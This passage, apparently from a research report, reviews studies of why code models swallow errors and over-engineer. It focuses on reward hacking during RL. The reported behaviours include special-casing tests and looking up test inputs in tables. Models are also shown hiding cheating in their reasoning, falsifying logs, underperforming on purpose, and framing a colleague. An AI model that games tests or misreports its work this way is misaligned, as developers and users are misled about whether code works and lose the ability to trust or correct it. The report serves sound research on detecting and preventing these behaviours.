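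Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, repaired code smells instead of deleting the functions that had them. A checker found about 203,000 smells in a public collection of Python functions, and a DeepSeek model rewrote the affected code, removing 91.6% of them. Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on the original or the repaired code and counted the smells in 1,000 functions from each:

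| Model | Before this fine-tuning | After original code | After repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

This fills the no-RL cells for both clean and contaminated examples, although all three models had already been through their developers' post-training. The effect is large, but two-thirds of the drop comes from names that break Python's conventions. Blocks that do nothing, the category closest to a swallowed error, fell from 14 to 1 across the three models, and 12 of the original 14 came from Qwen. Functions with overly complex logic, a category closer to over-engineering, fell from 50 to 21.

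The repaired code also differs from the original in that DeepSeek wrote the repairs, so a model that imitates it may be picking up DeepSeek's general style, not just the absence of smells. The same checker selected the code to repair and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that checker. In 50 projects with working tests, only 91.3% of the repairs preserved the code's behaviour.

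Training on examples of special-cased tests and similar tricks affects some models much more than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 ways to exploit a faulty test program, then tested them on 13 other ways. When asked to look for exploits, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35%. When not asked, gpt-oss-20b still used them about 25% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. Smaller Qwen 3 models also learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, during RL. A null result from one model family would be weak evidence, so the main comparisons should be repeated on a second family.

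### Preference training from two starting points

*Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (Sivapiran and Uddin, 2026) studies whether the effect of preference training depends on the training that came before it. The researchers used base and instruction-tuned versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote its own training data. For correctness, the preferred answer passed its tests and the rejected one failed. For quality, the researchers used separate prompts about matters such as readability and style. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several attempts.

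DPO improved base models much more than instruction-tuned ones. On HumanEval, it raised the Llama 3 8B base model's score from 37.2% to 53.0% but lowered the instruction-tuned version's from 61.0% to 56.1%. Averaged over models and tests of correctness, the relative gain was 28.8% for base models and 4.9% for instruction-tuned ones.

The quality results are harder to interpret. The headline 75% gain for CodeLlama's base model is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. Individual ratings supposedly start at 1, so averages this low suggest that many answers were unusable and scored zero. The same method lowered the instruction-tuned CodeLlama's score from 0.60 to 0.37.

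The study comes closest to the cells for test rewards and quality scores, but it trained on preference pairs instead of using RL. Its results support including an interaction in the design, but they cannot explain the interaction, because a base model and its instruction-tuned version differ in everything the developer did between them. The study also did not count any of the three defects.

### Changing the reward

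*The Weakest Link* (2026) used RL to train a Qwen base model with half a billion parameters on programming problems, with a reward from tests included in the prompts. The model learned to copy the tests into its code and appeared to solve 92.0% of a benchmark that also shows its tests. This fills the "visible tests" cell for a model without fine-tuning. Copying the tests earned reward, but there was no comparison run on hidden tests, so the result doesn't show how much of the copying a better reward would have prevented.

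Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran almost exactly that comparison, with weak and strong tests. Zhang trained two sets of models with RL on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps. The reward for one set was based on the original tests, about three per task, and the reward for the other on about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang used five seeds per reward and repeated the experiment on three families of small instruction-tuned models.

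Training with the weak tests rewarded some incorrect code. In the main family, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and classed 48% as wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one attempt that passed the weak tests, every passing attempt failed the strong tests, so training reinforced only those programs.

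Even so, the models hardly learned from it. On new tasks, the models trained on strong tests did only 0.20 percentage points better than those trained on weak tests, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the strong tests did not grow during training, and the models had made the same kinds of mistakes before RL began. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly selected errors the models already made rather than teaching new ones.

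This is the best evidence so far against a simple version of the pressure account, but the runs were short, the models were small, and Zhang measured correctness on short functions that had little to do with files or services. A scan found no signs of deliberate cheating. Because the starting models were already instruction-tuned, their existing mistakes could have come from pretraining or from example answers.

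A reward can have a much larger effect when the environment makes cheating easy. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b with RL in coding environments it could exploit, then tested it on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Averaged over repeated training runs, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the function-writing tasks, but only slightly on the repository tasks. They had also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations, and these versions still learned to cheat on the coding tasks. The design compares no RL with an exploitable reward, but OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b with RL, so the 3% may itself partly result from earlier rewards.

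### How often real tests reward wrong code

The "visible tests" treatment is realistic only if the tests that developers train models on accept bad code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this happens. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real repositories, he asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches (sets of code changes) that would pass the tests. He then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same range of inputs. For 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the patches, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

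An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6% for the first attacker, but three of its 14 "hackable" tasks turned out to accept only patches that matched the correct fix. The percentages also don't measure how often models cheat in training, because the attacker had seen part of the fix and was trying to cheat. Some patches that differ from the fix may also be valid alternatives.

Rajan's check of real training data is more relevant here. SWE-agent-LM-32B is an open coding agent fine-tuned on recorded sessions that ended with the tests passing. Of 873 patches from those sessions, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the task described. A model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9% of all the patches) to be wrong fixes and the rest harmless or unclear. One wrong fix skipped the exact path that the test checked. Another checked for the test's random numbers and looked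 up the answers in a table. Using the same method, Rajan found 5.4% wrong fixes in the data behind a second agent and 2.3% in a newer collection from Nvidia. No person labelled any of these cases, and a second model reviewer marked another 32 of the 169 as wrong.

Rajan did not train any models, so the audit provides no results for any cell of the design. It does help set the treatments, since contaminating 5% of the example answers is within the range found in real data. Its repaired tests could also serve as hidden tests. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first agent's data, Rajan now has a test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. Such tests need checking, because the correct solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that a model wrote in one repair run. Using faulty tests like those in the reward would penalize correct code.

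### Does filtering change more than the defect?

The most serious objection to the design is that defective code differs from other code in other ways too. Blanket exception handlers are probably most common in programs that read files, call web services or handle user input. Deleting the source files that contain them would leave a corpus with proportionally more arithmetic and less networking, and would change the average length and difficulty of the code. A model trained on the remaining code might swallow fewer errors because that code does different tasks, or more because it has few examples of handling failures at all.

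Replacing the defect and keeping the rest of the file answers most of this. Take this fragment:

```python
try:
    rate = fetch_rate("EUR")
except Exception:
    rate = 0
```

The repaired version has the same topic, the same `try` block and nearly the same length:

```python
try:
    rate = fetch_rate("EUR")
except Exception as error:
    raise RuntimeError("no exchange rate") from error
```

*Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025) describes a way to make such pairs. A model fixes one problem at a time, changing as little code as possible. A detector then confirms that the problem is gone, and the tests confirm that the program still works. The same method could also produce the clean and contaminated example answers from one set of programs.

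If a model makes the repairs, it will leave some of its own style in the code, as in the study by Xue and colleagues. To balance this, the same model could also edit the unfiltered corpus, making harmless changes of similar size, such as rewording the log message in a handler while leaving the defect in place. Simple rules could make many of the repairs without a model.

Some files have no tests, and some contain handlers that can't be repaired without knowing what the rest of the project expects. Researchers could swap those files for others with the same language, length, age and libraries. They could then hide the error-handling lines in both corpora and train a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier did no better than chance, the replacement would have changed little that it could detect besides the error handling.

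This works less well for over-engineering. Removing needless layers makes a program shorter, so a repaired file can't match the original in length. Adding more files from the same project would restore the token count, but the model would then see more programs. A gap in over-engineering between the filtered and unfiltered versions would therefore be weaker evidence of imitation than the same gap in swallowed errors.

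### A cheaper version

The design already saves most of the compute by continuing from a checkpoint. Training on 100 billion tokens takes about one-sixtieth of the compute needed to repeat Olmo 3's pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens. The drawback is that the checkpoint has already been trained on unfiltered code.

Small models trained from scratch, like the 150-million-parameter mathematics models in *Echo Chamber*, avoid that problem. Results from that study also suggest trying more than one RL method. In a supplementary test, GRPO generally led models to settle on one format, as the main method had, but it was less stable, and performance often collapsed briefly before recovering.

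Results from small models can also overstate the pressure account, since these models make more mistakes and so gain more from hiding failures. With very weak models, it can also be hard to tell exploits from buggy but honest attempts. EleutherAI set aside a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters partly because its honest attempts were so buggy that many passed only where the tests were incomplete, and those passes counted as exploits.

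A team with a tight budget would do better to drop treatments than repeats. Four kinds of model would be enough for the central question. Each would be trained on either unfiltered or defect-filtered code, fine-tuned on clean examples, and then given RL on either visible tests alone or visible plus hidden tests. Six repeats would take 12 rounds of continued training, 12 of fine-tuning and 24 of RL, for a total of 48 instead of 162. This version could compare imitation and pressure as causes of swallowed errors and show whether the effect of one depends on the other. It would provide little evidence about over-engineering, because testing that requires the quality score.

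## Would results from open models hold for frontier systems?

An experiment on Olmo 3 could show why one 7-billion-parameter model writes code that swallows errors. But most of the programmers who complain about this defect use commercial models that are probably far larger. Outside researchers haven't seen the rewards used to train those models and can't repeat the open-model experiments on them. When researchers tried to reproduce one result from a closed laboratory on open models, they succeeded only in part.

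### Anthropic's study and a reproduction on open models

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns to cheat on coding tests can begin to misbehave in unrelated ways. They trained models with RL in production coding environments, which are the tasks and tests Anthropic uses to train its own models. The models knew a few tricks for making failing code appear to pass, either from the prompt or from earlier training on synthetic documents, and RL made them use these tricks. In tests afterwards, the models were also more likely to commit sabotage, cooperate with malicious users, and pretend to share their developers' aims.

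Outsiders have neither the model's weights nor the environments, so they couldn't tell whether the result was peculiar to Anthropic's training. In March 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published a reproduction. It used Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. One version of the experiment worked like this:

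1. The team generated about 70,000 documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described three tricks for fooling a test program.
2. They trained each model on the documents twice, for a total of about 150 million tokens. The Olmo models were base models, but the gpt-oss models had already been through OpenAI's post-training.
3. They fine-tuned the models on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples.
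4. They ran RL on competitive programming problems, leaving out the easy ones, in an environment where all three tricks worked. Passing the tests counted four times as much as setting out the reasoning in the right format. The prompt did not mention the tricks.

In another version, the team left out the documents and instead described the tricks in the prompt, with an instruction not to use them. A configuration mistake produced a third version that had both the documents and the prompt.

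| Where the model learned of the tricks | Olmo 3 7B and 32B | gpt-oss-20b and 120b |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Cheated after most runs | Cheated after most runs |
| Documents | Both learned to cheat | Neither learned to cheat |
| Documents and prompt | Both learned to cheat | Both learned to cheat |

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. Averaged over six tests, the rate of misaligned answers was 6.4% in the worst prompted run and 12.8% in the worst run with documents alone, which used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo. Most of the 12.8% comes from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. It did so 65% of the time, while its rate on the other five tests averaged 2.4%. A second run of the same model, differing only in random seed, framed the colleague 39% of the time.

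The team also trained control models in the same environment with the tricks disabled. The larger Olmo showed a clear increase in misalignment over its control, but the smaller one's increase was uncertain because its control had also become more misaligned. gpt-oss-120b's misalignment score fell in the version with both documents and prompt.

The result that reproduced, cheating on tests, is the one closest to special-cased tests. It is good evidence that RL can make a rewarded trick common in models from different developers. But the researchers supplied the tricks, so the reproduction doesn't show how often a frontier model would discover one by itself, or how common cheating would be in the finished product.

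### Why the results might differ

Scale could explain the difference, since Anthropic's model is probably larger than any of the four. But the smaller Olmo had the higher misalignment scores in the document version, so these runs don't suggest that the effect grows with size. With only two sizes and two runs of each, they can't rule it out either.

The training before RL differed too. Anthropic trained its model on a small set of coding transcripts from an earlier production run, while AISI used general instruction data. The rest of Anthropic's post-training is unknown. AISI's environments were also less varied, because every task was a contest problem and the same three tricks always worked. A model might learn those tricks without learning anything general about cheating.

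Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. AISI replaced the original scoring instructions because those instructions counted gibberish and confused answers from open models as misaligned. Nobody outside Anthropic can rescore its model's answers in the same way.

Starting from gpt-oss is a particular problem because OpenAI had already trained it with RL. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of how to reduce reward hacking, used two older instruction-tuned models from before this kind of RL became standard, because prior RL could interact with the cheating under study or hide it. If gpt-oss had learned to solve contest problems honestly during OpenAI's RL, it might seldom have tried the tricks from the documents, leaving AISI's RL with little to reward.

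But gpt-oss does learn to cheat in some settings. In the experiment described in the previous section, Khursheed and colleagues taught the 20-billion-parameter version to cheat without any such documents. Another team used RL to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a more varied set of coding environments, without documents or hints. Both models found exploits fairly easily, but their scores on Anthropic's six tests stayed close to their starting values, so varied environments alone don't seem to produce the wider misbehaviour.

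OpenAI looked for the effect in a frontier model by running some of Anthropic's tests on o3 during RL, before any safety training, and found no misaligned behaviour. But o3 very rarely succeeded in cheating during that part of its training, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, which concerned models that had learned to cheat often.

The best way to find the cause would be to change only the model or only the environments. Anthropic could train one of its base models in AISI's public environments, or train Olmo 3 in Anthropic's production environments. If Olmo 3 then misbehaved as widely as Anthropic's model had, the environments would be a better explanation than the model.

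### The same training on different families

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Duke University, compared model families more directly in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They used the same training recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Like AISI, they trained base models on documents about the test environment, fine-tuned them on clean instruction data, and then ran RL with a test program that the models could fool. The RL ran for 500 steps on 1,461 difficult contest problems.

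All four models learned to cheat, but in different ways. Gemma and Llama mostly used one trick, and the larger Qwen model used another. The smaller Qwen model learned Gemma's trick later and used it less. Both Qwen models also hard-coded answers to the test cases, which the documents were not chosen to teach. When they cheated, Gemma and Llama almost always hid or disguised it in their written reasoning, while the Qwen models did so about 30% of the time.

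These are differences between whole models, so they may come from the pretraining data, the architecture or something else. They also depend on the experiment. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated in the Countdown experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, but it learned to cheat here. It would be a mistake to call a model family "resistant" because of one experiment, or to be reassured about a frontier system because one open model didn't cheat.

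The Meta team's next experiment found a case where small models are a bad guide to large ones. They took the larger Qwen model after RL, collected ten of its passing solutions to other tasks, and showed them to untrained models as reference code. Many of the solutions contained its trick. They then counted how often each model used one of the known tricks in its own solution:

| Model shown the reference code | Solutions that cheated |
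|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |

Someone who tested only the first three would conclude that models seldom copy this trick from code they are shown. Hu and colleagues suggest that copying takes both the ability to use the trick and a willingness to do so, which would explain why some stronger models copy it and others don't. The two Claude models differ by 67 percentage points, so a single "frontier rate" would be misleading even for one developer's models.

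This experiment varied the prompt, not the training, so it can't show how RL would change these models. The cheating rates also depend on whether the model retries after seeing error messages. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt, but it cheated in 24.9% of the cases where it failed and received the error messages.

### Do the mechanisms carry over?

Small open models plausibly reveal causes that also operate in large ones, because at any size next-token prediction makes common code more probable and RL makes rewarded code more probable. In the sales-report example, hiding a failure gained (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the chance that the code works and *s* is the share of tests that still pass when it doesn't. That formula doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

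A larger model has a higher *p* on the same task. Suppose *s* is 0.75. A small model whose lookup fails 40% of the time gains 0.30 by hiding failures, while a large model whose lookup fails 2% of the time gains only 0.015. But developers have little reason to train a model on tasks it nearly always solves, because RL provides no learning signal when every attempt earns the same reward. If they choose harder tasks, on which the large model's lookup also fails 40% of the time, the gain is 0.30 again. Researchers who want to know whether an effect shrinks with size should therefore compare models both on the same tasks and on tasks that are equally hard for each model.

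Results on long programming tasks fit this argument. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features but not the hidden tests, which combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests, though the drop was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Among the worst 10% of runs, the drop grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

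So greater capability helps on a fixed task, but the problem returns as tasks get bigger. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That label is too broad, because an agent can fail to make two features work together without gaming the tests. But some of the gap was plainly special-casing. For example, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

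The opposing view is that the defects users see depend on scale and on private rewards. Some behaviour, such as adapting code to a guess about how someone will grade it, may need a capable model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 increasingly followed its supposed grader on three style features during RL, one of which was defensive coding. Defensive coding is close to two of the defects in this report. If a frontier model adds checks because it believes its grader rewards them, how often it does so will depend on what it learned from that company's graders. A small model that doesn't reason about graders would not reproduce this behaviour.

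The honesty results from the same checkpoints show how large the change can be. A late checkpoint broke a promise to finish its task 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points within one training run, with the model's size unchanged. An experiment on an open model with a short RL run might miss an effect like this even if the model were large enough.

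AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tested closed models on hacking exercises. It found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training techniques matter substantially. The rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This is weak evidence, because five models from two companies are too few to establish a trend or rule one out, and the exercises involved breaking into simulated systems rather than ordinary programming.

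The two views are less opposed than they sound. A small model could correctly show that partial credit encourages swallowed errors and still give a useless estimate of how often a commercial model swallows them. Experiments on images have already produced a result of this kind. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models of four sizes to answer questions about pictures:

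| Parameters | Hacking rate, clean data | Hacking rate, ambiguous data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 30.6% | 5.1 points |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 19.9% | 3.3 points |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 19.5% | 5.0 points |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 15.8% | 3.9 points |

The rate more than halved as the models grew, but ambiguous data still added three to five points. These models all used the better of two rewards, and the other reward favoured the wrong outputs at every size.

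A similar pattern for code would be strong evidence that mechanisms carry over. Researchers would have to make the same change to the reward at several model sizes, in at least two families, and find that it reduced swallowed errors by a similar amount or proportion each time. The evidence would be stronger if they also published a prediction for a larger model before anyone trained it. The largest Olmo 3 has only 32 billion parameters, so even a steady trend would probably have to be extrapolated a long way to reach frontier models.

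The view that scale and private rewards matter most would gain support if the effect disappeared or reversed in larger models. It would also gain support if otherwise identical models had very different defect rates when trained with different rewards, and hardly any defects when trained with the public rewards researchers normally use. In the second case, experiments on public rewards would be a poor guide to commercial products, whatever the model's size.

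### What laboratories could disclose

The companies could test many of these predictions and publish the results without releasing weights. OpenAI has already published figures by training stage for other behaviour. In a test that pressured o3 to falsify a log, the model did so or otherwise misbehaved in 95.2% of cases late in RL, but in 0.7% in the released version. In another test, which gave the model a reason to answer questions badly on purpose, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% between the same two points. With equivalent figures for swallowed errors, outsiders could see whether the defect grew during RL and whether later training reduced it.

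OpenAI has also traced an odd habit to a particular reward. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company investigated:

1. It found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.
2. It compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets.
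3. It tracked the habit during training and found that it also grew in answers without the Nerdy prompt.
4. It searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the words.

The same steps would work for blanket exception handlers or unneeded fallbacks. They would not quite prove the cause, because OpenAI compared how the reward scored existing answers and did not report a second training run without that reward. The goblins also show a limit of open-model research. Any model could be rewarded for a habit and then fine-tuned on the results, but experiments on Olmo would not have predicted that this particular habit would involve goblins.

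Coding companies probably have many comparisons like this already. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company had been discarding training examples in which its model made an invalid request to read a file or run a command (a broken tool call). The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. If it published how often the model made them before and after the fix, readers could see how much effect this one reward change had.

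For the defects in this report, four disclosures would be especially useful:

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Defect rates in the base model and after each later stage | Whether the defect appears at the same stage as in open models |
| Defect rates from two runs that differ in one reward | Whether better tests reduce the defect by as much as in open models |
| The reward that code keeps when it hides a failure | Whether open experiments used a realistic incentive |
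| The share of fine-tuning answers that contain the defect | Whether open experiments used a realistic number of bad examples |

The third would fill the biggest gap in the pressure account, and it should take little work to produce. A company could take working solutions to its own training tasks, break one step in each, and score two versions, one that stops with an error and one that catches the error and invents a value. If the first kept 10% of the reward on average and the second kept 45%, hiding a failure would raise the average by 35 percentage points. The company would have to publish only those averages, not its tests.

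Running a frontier model through RL twice would be expensive, but a company could compare rewards on smaller models trained with the same data and graders. Results at several sizes would help show whether findings from open models apply to the company's frontier model. To make the numbers comparable, the company would have to publish its prompts and defect detector so that researchers could use both to test Olmo 3.

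A company could still publish only the comparisons that make it look good. An outside body such as AISI could reduce that risk by choosing the tasks and comparisons in advance, if the company agreed to publish the results whatever they were.
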